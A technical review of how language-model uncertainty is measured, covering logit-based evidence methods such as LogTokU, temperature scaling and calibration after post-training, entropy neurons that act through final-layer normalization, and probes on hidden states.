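Some researchers think softmax discards information that would show whether a model has learned the answer to a question. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 to name a president. Its top token got a probability of only 0.377 because many names are correct. A model that had learned none of those names could produce equally flat probabilities. They suggest the raw logits distinguish the two cases, since a model trained on a question 3,000 times should produce larger logits than one trained on it three times.

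Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits and treats them as the parameters α_1, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Larger parameters correspond to more observations. With α_0 for their sum and ψ for the digamma function (roughly a logarithm), the method computes two kinds of uncertainty:

aleatoric: AU = −Σ_k (α_k/α_0) (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1))
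epistemic: EU = K / Σ_k (α_k + 1)

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when several tokens have similar logits, and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when all the logits are small. A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU). A comma that many other words could replace would have high AU and low EU. Ma and colleagues interpret this combination to mean that the model has more than one good answer.

The objection is that a constant added to all logits changes the evidence but no probability. Ma and colleagues raise it themselves, with logits of 20 and 18 against 30 and 28. Both pairs give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Yet EU falls from 0.050 to 0.033, and the reliability rises from 29 to 44. (AU also uses shares of the logits instead of probabilities. The first token's share is 20/38, or 53%, so AU comes out close to its value for an even split.)

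A constant that was the same for every prompt would do little harm, because it wouldn't change which prompts had the most evidence. But adding a vector u to every row of W_U adds u · x to the logits, and x differs between prompts. Compare the usual x with the one for a second prompt, (0.548, 1.643, 0), before and after adding u = (0, 1, 0) to all three rows:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
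| Log-sum-exp with the original rows | 3.622 | 2.839 |
| Log-sum-exp with the shifted rows | 4.170 | 4.483 |

The first prompt has more "evidence" in one model and less in the other, even though the two models assign identical probabilities to everything. Tied embeddings don't always rule this out, because in GPT-2 one can subtract u from every position vector, which leaves each h_0 unchanged.

### What training does to the common shift

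Ma and colleagues reply that training constrains the scale. They rewrite the cross-entropy loss as the loss of an evidence-based classifier plus terms that penalize large logits. The algebra is correct, but it can't do what they need. A common shift leaves the total unchanged, so it must change the two parts by equal and opposite amounts. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, gives the general result. If one adds a to every logit, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is

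Σ_v (p_v − y_v) = 1 − 1 = 0

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss. Under plain gradient descent with untied embeddings, each row of the unembedding matrix moves in proportion to (p_v − y_v) x. Since p_v − y_v sums to zero over the vocabulary, these movements cancel and the average row stays where it started.

Most language models use the Adam optimizer instead, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of its past gradients. Frequent and rare tokens then get different divisors, so the movements no longer cancel. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes the rows' common shift to this step. The average logit equals the average row times x, so some of what LogTokU counts as evidence may be a by-product of the optimizer.

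Regularization does restrict the shift, but no common form of it refers to how much a model knows:

- Weight decay penalizes the squared lengths of the rows. Among all shifted copies of W_U, the penalty is smallest for the one whose average row is zero.
- Z-loss, which Google's PaLM and several later models use, adds λ (log-sum-exp)² to the loss, usually with λ = 0.0001. If it worked perfectly, the log-sum-exp would be zero for every prompt and each logit would equal ln p_v. There would be no extra evidence left to measure.
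- Gemma 2's soft cap makes the probabilities depend on the shift.
- Centering, which Stollenwerk and colleagues propose, subtracts the average row after every training step.

After centering, the log-sum-exp depends on the probabilities alone. The average logit is then zero, and averaging ln p_v = z_v − log-sum-exp over the V tokens gives

log-sum-exp = −(1/V) Σ_v ln p_v

In the example, this is 1.614. For a real vocabulary, it is mostly an average over tens of thousands of tokens that have almost no chance of coming next.

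Engineers use these methods because large logits cause rounding errors that can ruin a training run. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and found that centering and soft-capping kept training more stable than z-loss did. Developers have good reasons to suppress the size of the logits, even though evidence methods rely on it.

### What the experiments find all the same

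None of this proves that raw logits are uninformative. A quantity that the loss doesn't control can still happen to be larger on familiar material. Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a correct answer gets a higher reliability than an incorrect one:

| Model | Probability | Entropy | LogTokU |
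|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.4 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.4 | 72.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7 | 68.6 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 | 66.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.2 | 64.0 | 69.7 |

LogTokU scores highest on all six models, beating entropy by 2.4 to 7.5 points. But it did less well in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026), which used it as a baseline for Qwen and Gemma models. There it scored above plain log probability on only three of eleven model-dataset pairs, two of them on TruthfulQA. With Gemma on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, LogTokU scored 0.224 and log probability scored 0.686.

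A related method samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and scores each group by the average raw logit of its tokens. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) compares this with semantic entropy, which uses only the probabilities of the groups. On two question sets, the raw-logit score was better by 4.5 and 5.2 points with Qwen3-8B, and by 2.8 and 5.9 points with Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B. When all the sampled answers agree, semantic entropy is always zero, so it does no better than chance. On those questions, the raw-logit score achieved between 58.9% and 66.7%.

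That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logits' scale. A raw logit z_v is ln p_v plus the log-sum-exp of all the logits, and semantic entropy ignores the probabilities of individual tokens whenever the answers agree, so the ln p_v part could account for the whole gain. Running the same method with ln p_v in place of z_v would test this. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) includes both scores when ranking scientific hypotheses, to check whether a result depends on normalization.

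Work on image classifiers gives more support for using raw scores, but also a reason for caution. *TriScore* (2026) notes that log-sum-exp often detects unfamiliar images better than the top probability does, but that it mixes evidence about the image with offsets left over from training. *TriScore* therefore subtracts each class's average logit first. For language models, *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) learns to convert a pretrained model's outputs to evidence instead of using the raw values. Other papers still treat the raw logits as evidence. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) computes evidence for a closed model from the logits of a smaller proxy that reproduces its answers. The shift common to all of those logits comes from the proxy's training, so it can hardly reflect the closed model's training data.

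### Temperature scaling and its limits

Calibration is a separate problem from ranking. A model can rank its answers sensibly by confidence and still be 20 percentage points too confident in all of them. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which sets T to the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions with known answers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is a single best T as long as the model gets at least one of these questions wrong. If it gets them all right, the best T is zero, so a small calibration set can make a model more overconfident. They also prove that, apart from shifts common to all logits, temperature scaling is the only linear transformation that never changes the top-ranked answer.

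One number can't fix errors that differ between subjects, a limit that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists along with the need for calibration data that resemble real use. Suppose a model answers questions with two options and always gives its choice 90%. It is right on 90% of geography questions and 50% of medical ones, and the set has equally many of each. The fitted temperature is

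T = ln 9 / ln(7/3) = 2.59

which turns every 90% into 70%. The model is right 70% of the time, so calibration on the mixed set is now perfect. But it is 20 points underconfident in geography, where it had been exactly right, and still 20 points overconfident in medicine.

A more flexible curve doesn't help here. Isotonic regression can fit any rising function from stated to corrected probability, but it would also map both subjects from 90% to 70%, since both start from the same number. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) uses this method alongside temperature scaling in a study of calibration across languages.

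Changing the temperature can't move a good answer up the model's ranking. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared a range of temperatures with fine-tuning on tasks where outputs should be valid and follow a target distribution. At T = 3, no more than 30% of any model's outputs were valid, and at T = 5 almost none were. No temperature matched the combination of validity and fit to the target that fine-tuning achieved.

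Raising T always raises the entropy of a single next-token distribution, but it can lower the entropy of a whole text. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two tokens. At T = 1, the first token is 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second token is close to a coin toss after a 1 and nearly certain after a 0. The entropy of the pair falls from 1.077 nats at T = 0.1 to 1.058 at T = 1/3, because the model starts with 0 more often at the higher temperature.

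### The effect of post-training

Pretraining pushes towards calibration because of its loss. If a token is right a fraction q of the time and the model gives it p, the expected loss in a two-way choice is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different optimum. The expected reward is p q + (1 − p)(1 − q). With q = 0.7 this equals 0.3 + 0.4p, which keeps growing until p = 1. The best policy is to be certain of an answer that is right 70% of the time. In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which stops the drift before it gets that far.

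The evidence fits this account. Mattei and Loureiro, citing a 2025 study by Nakkiran and colleagues, report that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, both on the next token and on the meaning of answers, but that reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning make calibration worse. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also notes that training on human preferences can substantially change a model's confidence. It proposes learning the calibration together with the task instead of correcting the probabilities afterwards.

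*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) shows how large the damage can be, although for confidence that a model writes out as a number, not for its logits. After reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the best temperature for correcting the model's stated confidence on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 47.9. That correction turns a stated 90% into 51%. It doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so a model made to skip its least certain questions would still skip the same ones.

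### The next word and the truth

Even a perfectly calibrated next-token distribution is over words, not meanings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two distributions and gives an example of each giving a misleading picture of confidence. When asked for an opinion, a small Qwen model spreads its probability over many phrasings of the same view, so the token entropy is high even though the meaning stays the same. On a maths question, the model's sampled answers agree with one another but are wrong.

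Semantic entropy deals with the first problem by adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. In the "Paris" example, treating the two spellings as one outcome lowers the entropy from 1.114 to 0.546 nats.

Consistency across sampled answers can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. A model that learned a falsehood, or that always makes the same guess, is as consistent as one that learned the correct answer. Ma, Pan and colleagues report that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are incorrect. The shares can be estimated from their figures because an uninformative score has an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the fraction of correct answers. By this estimate, about 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers are wrong on Chinese factual questions and 25% on TriviaQA. For ERNIE, the shares are about 23% and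 14%.

Token probabilities are not much better at exposing such errors. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. It graded its own answers, and its grades agreed substantially with those of a larger model with web search. The average probability per token (a geometric mean) was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. The five most confident wrong answers averaged about 0.95.

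Part of the reason is that most of the words in an answer don't carry the fact the question asks for. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens. Nine repeat the question or complete a set phrase, with a probability of 0.99 each, and the tenth is the name that answers the question, with a probability of 0.40. The geometric mean is 0.90, the same as for Qwen's correct answers. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tries to limit this dilution by combining the average entropy with the highest entropy in the text, and comparing both with their usual values in faithful answers. This would flag the name at 0.40, but not a wrong name to which the model gives a probability of 0.95.

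One of Kazei's questions was who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model confidently named the wrong person, although the correct answer, Rod Steiger, was very likely in its training data. Its refusals also consisted of high-probability tokens, since a model can be almost certain how to say that it doesn't know.

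## How models adjust confidence through directions the unembedding matrix barely reads

A model can lower its confidence by lengthening the hidden state in a direction that doesn't contribute to any logit, because the final normalization then shrinks the components that do. Several language models have neurons in their last layer that work mostly this way.

### The singular values of W_U

The singular value decomposition finds the directions to which a matrix responds most and least. It writes W_U as a product of three matrices:

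W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns v_1, …, v_d of V are perpendicular directions of length one in the space of hidden states. Σ contains one singular value σ_i for each, from largest to smallest, and U contains the matching directions in the space of logits. For every i,

|W_U v_i| = σ_i

so moving x by one unit along v_i changes the logits by a vector of length σ_i. Directions with a singular value of zero make up the null space, and movement along them changes no logit at all. In the three-token example the singular values are 2.303, 1.303 and 0. The zero belongs to the third coordinate, because every row of W_U has a zero there.

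Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers work with the directions with the smallest ones, called the effective null space. They usually subtract the average row from W_U first. Otherwise, a direction that raised every logit equally would have a large singular value, even though it doesn't change any probabilities.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th of 768. Carlini and colleagues had found that this model's logits span only about 757 dimensions. A matrix like this would produce that result no matter how much the hidden states varied along the directions with near-zero singular values.

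Training oddly leaves such directions unused, even though they could help predict tokens. Dropout, a training method that sets random components to zero and so encourages redundant storage of information, may be part of the cause. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among about the ten smallest. This comparison of one pair of small models isn't conclusive, and it doesn't rule out an effective null space in models trained without dropout.

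### Adding a third coordinate

Suppose a neuron in the last layer adds (0, 0, 4) to the hidden state (3, 1, 0), giving h = (3, 1, 4). The dot products of h with the three rows are still 6, 4 and 1. However, the root mean square rises from 1.826 to 2.944, so the normalized vector is

x = (1.019, 0.340, 1.359)

and all three logits shrink by the same factor:

| Hidden state | "Paris" | "Rome" | "the" | Entropy (nats) |
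|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.715 | 0.239 | 0.046 | 0.724 |
| (3, 1, 4) | 0.592 | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.912 |

The neuron has the same effect as a temperature of 2.944/1.826 = 1.61. More generally, if a neuron adds a vector n that lies in the null space and is perpendicular to h, the temperature it produces is

T = √(1 + |n|²/|h|²)

To double the temperature, n has to be 1.73 times as long as h. These neurons can also raise confidence. If the hidden state is (3, 1, 4), a neuron that adds (0, 0, −2) shortens it, and the probability of "Paris" goes back up to 0.669.

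Direct logit attribution misses this mechanism completely, because the neuron's dot products with the rows of W_U are all zero.

The division is guaranteed to preserve the order of the tokens only if the logits have no bias, a constant that the division doesn't shrink. If the logit for "the" included a constant of 2, the neuron would lower it only from 2.548 to 2.340. The logit for "Paris" would fall from 3.286 to 2.038, so "the" would rank first. GPT-2's constants favour common tokens, so a longer hidden state should shift its predictions towards common tokens as well as flatten them.

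### How researchers found entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues credit Katz and Belinkov (2023) with first noticing GPT-2 neurons that have long output vectors but little effect on the logits. Katz and Belinkov guessed that these neurons add a constant bias. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found them independently in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), while comparing existing GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. They were looking for neurons that activate on the same inputs in all five models, which only 1% to 5% of neurons do. They found that raising the activation of a small set of last-layer neurons changed the entropy of the prediction much more than raising the activation of others, and named these entropy neurons.

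Stolfo and colleagues then worked out the mechanism. They searched the last layer, where nothing comes between a neuron and the output except the final normalization and W_U. Their first criterion was a low value of

LogitVar = variance over all tokens v of cos(w_v, w_out)

The first criterion was a low LogitVar, which means the neuron pushes all logits by about the same amount and so hardly changes the probabilities. The second was a long output vector w_out. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so training would presumably have shrunk them if they did nothing. Six neurons in GPT-2 small stood out on both criteria.

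To measure what such a neuron does, they set its activation to its average n̄ and recomputed the loss:

h' = h + (n̄ − n) w_out

The average absolute change in the loss is the neuron's total effect. The direct effect is the same quantity with the divisor held at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through the final normalization is then

1 − direct effect / total effect

If the neuron that adds (0, 0, 4) has an average activation of zero and the right answer is "Paris", removing its output changes the loss by 0.189 nats. When the divisor is held fixed, removing the output doesn't change the loss, so the share of the effect that comes through the divisor is 1. An ordinary neuron that contributes the (0, 1, 0) in (3, 1, 0) has a total effect of 0.147 nats and a direct effect of 0.128 nats, so its share is only 0.13.

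On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen GPT-2 neurons did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. These six also write almost exclusively into the effective null space. The measure of this is

ρ = |V_0ᵀ w_out| / |w_out|

where the columns of V_0 are the directions with the smallest singular values, 12 of them for GPT-2 small. A random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768) = 0.125. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ were also the ones with the largest share passing through normalization.

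LLaMA-2 7B has a distinct group of neurons with the same two properties. When the researchers ablated last-layer neurons across 4,000 tokens, this group changed the entropy but rarely changed which token ranked first. Normalization explained about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. More than half of the effect in Pythia and Gemma is therefore direct, so being an "entropy neuron" is better understood as a matter of degree than as belonging to a separate kind.

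### Hedging

In GPT-2 small, the strongest entropy neuron is number 2378 in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average and compared the loss on each token. Without the cap, the neuron slightly raised the loss where the model's prediction was right, but prevented very large losses where the model was confidently wrong. In one web text, for example, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA-2 7B showed the same pattern.

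Raising the entropy has this effect whatever the neuron responds to, so even a neuron that fired at random would produce it. In the three-token example, the third coordinate raises the loss by 0.19 nats if "Paris" is correct and lowers it by 0.85 nats if "the" is correct. The neuron improves calibration only if it fires more often when the model is overconfident, and the better evidence for that comes from repeated text.

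When a passage repeats, a model can predict the second copy almost perfectly by looking up the first. Attention heads called induction heads do this by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and promoting the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and found that GPT-2's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, while the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When they capped neuron 2378 at its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been suppressing much of the confidence that repetition would otherwise produce.

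Ordinary text rarely repeats 100 tokens verbatim. On 1,000 web texts in which a sequence of six tokens recurred, capping the neuron lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another entropy neuron, number 2870, also mattered on these texts. It fires on the first few repeated tokens and then falls off. This timing makes sense because a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" doesn't guarantee a second "Smith", but a long run of matches makes further copying much safer.

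The signal comes at least partly from the induction heads. The researchers effectively switched heads off by forcing them to attend only to the first token in the text. Doing this to the strongest induction head cut neuron 2378's activation from about 9 to roughly 4, while switching off comparison heads in the same layers did little. Replacing the strongest induction head's output with its average over repeated passages lowered the activation only to about 8. The average contains no information about which token to copy, so the neuron must respond mostly to a general sign that text is repeating. Adding the same average output in the first copy did not activate the neuron much, so other components must also be involved. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was not strong, and later layers seem to pass the signal on.

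### Token-frequency neurons

Entropy neurons flatten the distribution regardless of which tokens are involved. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the unigram distribution, in which each token's probability is its share f_v of the training text. Without useful context, a model's best prediction is this distribution, and the output of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was indeed closer to it when the entropy was higher.

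The test resembles the one for entropy neurons, with a direction in the space of logits in place of the divisor. That direction has one entry for each token:

r_v = ln f_v − average of ln f over the vocabulary

If l is the vector of logits before a neuron's ablation and l' the vector afterwards, the corrected logits are

l' + ((l · r − l' · r) / |r|²) r

This restores the component along r and keeps every other change. Comparing the loss with and without the correction gives the share of a neuron's effect that works through token frequency. For some neurons in GPT-2 small and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, this share was about 0.6.

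In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons still changed the distance from the unigram distribution more than these neurons did. The constants in GPT-2's logits could partly explain this, since they have more influence when the rest of the logits shrink.

In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, neuron 417 in the last layer moves the output towards the unigram distribution by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This is possible because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. The neuron raises entropy in ordinary text. In repeated passages, however, capping its activation raised entropy, so there the neuron must make the model more confident. This is probably because suppressing common tokens flattens the distribution when a common token is the most likely and sharpens it when a rare one is. The effect of entropy neurons doesn't depend on the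 most likely token in this way.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through normalization, they should stop working without it. Baroni and colleagues could test this because they had removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in one normalization step at a time with a constant, its average over many tokens, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. An extra loss term kept the lengths of the hidden states from varying too much. A control model got the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm. On a filtered collection of text, the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best version with it.

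The same three neurons scored highest as entropy neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 medium. These are the results of setting all three to their average activations:

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Change in entropy | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Falls by over 3% | About 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Falls, but by less | Smaller than in the original |
| Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | None measurable | None measurable |

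The last row confirms the mechanism, but the result is not very surprising. With a constant divisor, a neuron's total effect equals its direct effect, and Stolfo and colleagues had already found that such neurons have small direct effects. The first row is better evidence of how much these neurons matter. Three of the strongest entropy neurons together changed the loss by only about a thousandth, so their net benefit to prediction on ordinary text is small, even if they help a lot on a few tokens. In GPT-2 XL, unlike the other models, ablating the top three moved confidence in the opposite direction.

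The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The disabled neurons probably don't account for the whole drop in entropy, which was nearly 12%, because ablating the top three in the original model lowered entropy by only a little over 3%.

A direct comparison in GPT-2 small gives a stronger reason to think that the lost neurons don't explain the whole difference between the models. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control, its entropy fell to about 2.785 nats, the same as in the model without LayerNorm. If the neurons explained the whole difference, the losses should have matched too. They still differed by about 0.06 nats, or 2%, so one model's confidence was less well placed even though both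 were equally confident on average.

Removing LayerNorm everywhere also changes the input to every attention head and MLP. Baroni and colleagues suggest that these inputs vary more in size, which may damage other ways of representing uncertainty. Fine-tuning also accounts for some of the change. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy was 2.396 nats originally, 2.358 after fine-tuning with LayerNorm, and 2.381 after fine-tuning without it, so of the two fine-tuned models, the one without LayerNorm was less confident. Removing only the *final* normalization would better isolate the entropy neurons' contribution.

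### Weakly read directions in earlier layers

In the last layer, the null space can affect the output only through normalization. In earlier layers, it can also do so through later attention heads and MLPs, which can respond to directions that W_U ignores. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied how LLaMA-2 models use the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which he calls "dark".

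He found that models use them mainly for attention sinks. A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, usually to the special token that opens every text. What it copies from there should disturb the prediction as little as possible. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector at this first position, which stays there until the last few layers erase it.

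Removing the dark directions from the hidden states after an early layer badly damaged the model's predictions. To find out why, Cancedda swapped the dark components between different texts, which scrambles them at every position except the first, where all texts have the same hidden state. Swapping them caused no sudden change in the loss, but removing them from only the first position did. When he kept the dark directions and removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

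A long component in the effective null space therefore doesn't by itself indicate low confidence, particularly in the middle layers or at the first token. Attention sinks may not even require a long vector. In Baroni and colleagues' models without LayerNorm, the first token's hidden state was no longer unusually long, yet the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on it fell only from 55% to 45%.

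### Replications on newer models

Two studies from 2025 extend the work to newer models, with mixed results. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, which let them look for directions that don't correspond to any single neuron. Only 0.4% of the autoencoder's directions near the output aligned with the effective null space, but three quarters of those were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Removing some of them changed the entropy far more than removing random directions, and this effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the divisor. The combined activation of one pair of opposite directions also correlated strongly with the model's entropy. Other directions in the same group had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest these may belong to attention sinks.

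In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in five models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They dropped output vector length as a criterion because the neurons that write into the effective null space in Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than other neurons. This weakens the argument that the neurons must be important because training preserved their length. Researchers also choose where to draw the boundary of the null space. In GPT-2 small, Tighidet and colleagues count 40 directions, while Stolfo and colleagues count 12.

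They then tested whether the neurons restrain copying when a text contradicts what the model has learned, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can follow the text ("Italy"), its memory ("France"), or neither. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the text's version after ablation, with the average for 100 random sets of neurons in brackets:

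| Model | From neither to the text | From memory to the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The effect is real in most of the models but small, and ablating these neurons changed no more than 1% of answers in any model. Most of the answers that changed had followed neither the context nor the model's memory. Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B were the only models in which ablating entropy neurons moved more answers from memory to the context than ablating random neurons did.

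The small numbers are expected because the study used greedy decoding. Without a bias, a neuron that writes only into the null space scales all logits by the same factor and can never change the top token. Any switch must come from the part of the neuron's output outside the null space. That part can have a large effect at high activations. When the researchers set Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons to about three standard deviations above their average, 99.5% of the answers changed source. Measuring the probability of each answer would be a better test of the neurons' role, because it can change substantially while the top answer stays the same.

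Mistral-7B was released in 2023, and Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 in 2024. Tests on models released in 2025 or 2026 seem to be rare or nonexistent, so it is unclear whether current models regulate confidence in this way. The experiments on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 also don't cover post-training, which often makes models overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) addresses this gap by comparing entropy neurons in base and post-trained models. Further tests on small open models should require little compute, since the longest run in Stolfo and colleagues' study took about 12 hours on a single Nvidia A100.

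## Uncertainty signals in intermediate layers and selected directions

A model computes its final probabilities from the hidden state h_L, so any sign of an error in the probabilities is also in h_L, which may contain other signs that the probabilities lose. When a model gives a wrong name a probability of 0.95, entropy is low and the margin is large, as they would be for a confident correct answer, but the hidden state might still differ in some direction from the hidden states that produce correct answers. To test this, researchers train classifiers on hidden states, or choose directions in advance, and check whether these predict errors better than entropy does.

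### AUROC

Most of these studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If s is a confidence score, then for one correct and one wrong answer drawn at random

AUROC = P(s_correct > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_correct = s_wrong)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a confidence score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

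AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five confidences would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83. AUROC also has an advantage over accuracy because it doesn't depend on the share of correct answers. In *LLM Microscope*, a detector that labels every answer from Gemma 2 9B "correct" is right on 73.5% of the trivia questions in the test set, but its AUROC is 0.5.

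The two answers in a pair usually belong to different questions, so a high AUROC can be partly due to separating easy questions from hard ones.

### Four points of measurement

Liang and colleagues compare four points in the computation: the separate outputs of attention heads and MLPs, the hidden state, the token probabilities, and the distribution over the meanings of whole answers. Each determines the next, but each step loses information. Different sets of component outputs can add up to the same hidden state. The hidden states (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0), which differ only in scale, give the same token probabilities. The answers "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one meaning.

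W_U discards very little information. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals (w_a − w_b) · x, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives far more of these equations than x has components. Unless W_U has a singular value of zero, the full distribution determines x exactly, and only what the normalization removed, such as the length of h_L, is lost. In practice, the loss that matters comes from reducing the probabilities to a few summaries. A detector that uses only those summaries may miss a pattern that a detector with access to the hidden state finds easily.

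Liang and colleagues measure this practical loss with trained probes that predict whether an answer is correct. The first probe gets features of the answer's meaning, based on the model's top answer and 20 sampled ones. The next also gets features of the token probabilities, the next adds hidden states, and the last adds component outputs. The gap at W_U is the gain in AUROC from adding the hidden states. The datasets are TriviaQA, PopQA (another set of factual questions) and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

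| Dataset | Model | Meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden states | + components | Gap at W_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.004 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.005 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.036 |
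| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.006 |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.008 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.004 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 | −0.003 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.001 |

The table also gives a rough idea of the noise. Adding features can't remove information, yet it lowered the AUROC in three places, by up to 0.005. Most of the gaps at W_U are about that size. Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a clear gap, on the two sets of open-ended questions. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state. But the Llama model is also instruction-tuned, and its gaps are close to those of the Qwen base model.

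The gains are small partly because every probe already had information from 20 sampled answers. The experiment doesn't show how much information a hidden state would add beyond the entropy of a single run. The probes also need labelled answers, and the table doesn't show how well they transfer between datasets.

Liang and colleagues also tested measures that need no such training, including mean token entropy and semantic entropy. All scored at or below the probe for the same measurement point, though semantic entropy came close. INSIDE, which compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, did no better than chance on MMLU, where the samples have nearly identical hidden states.

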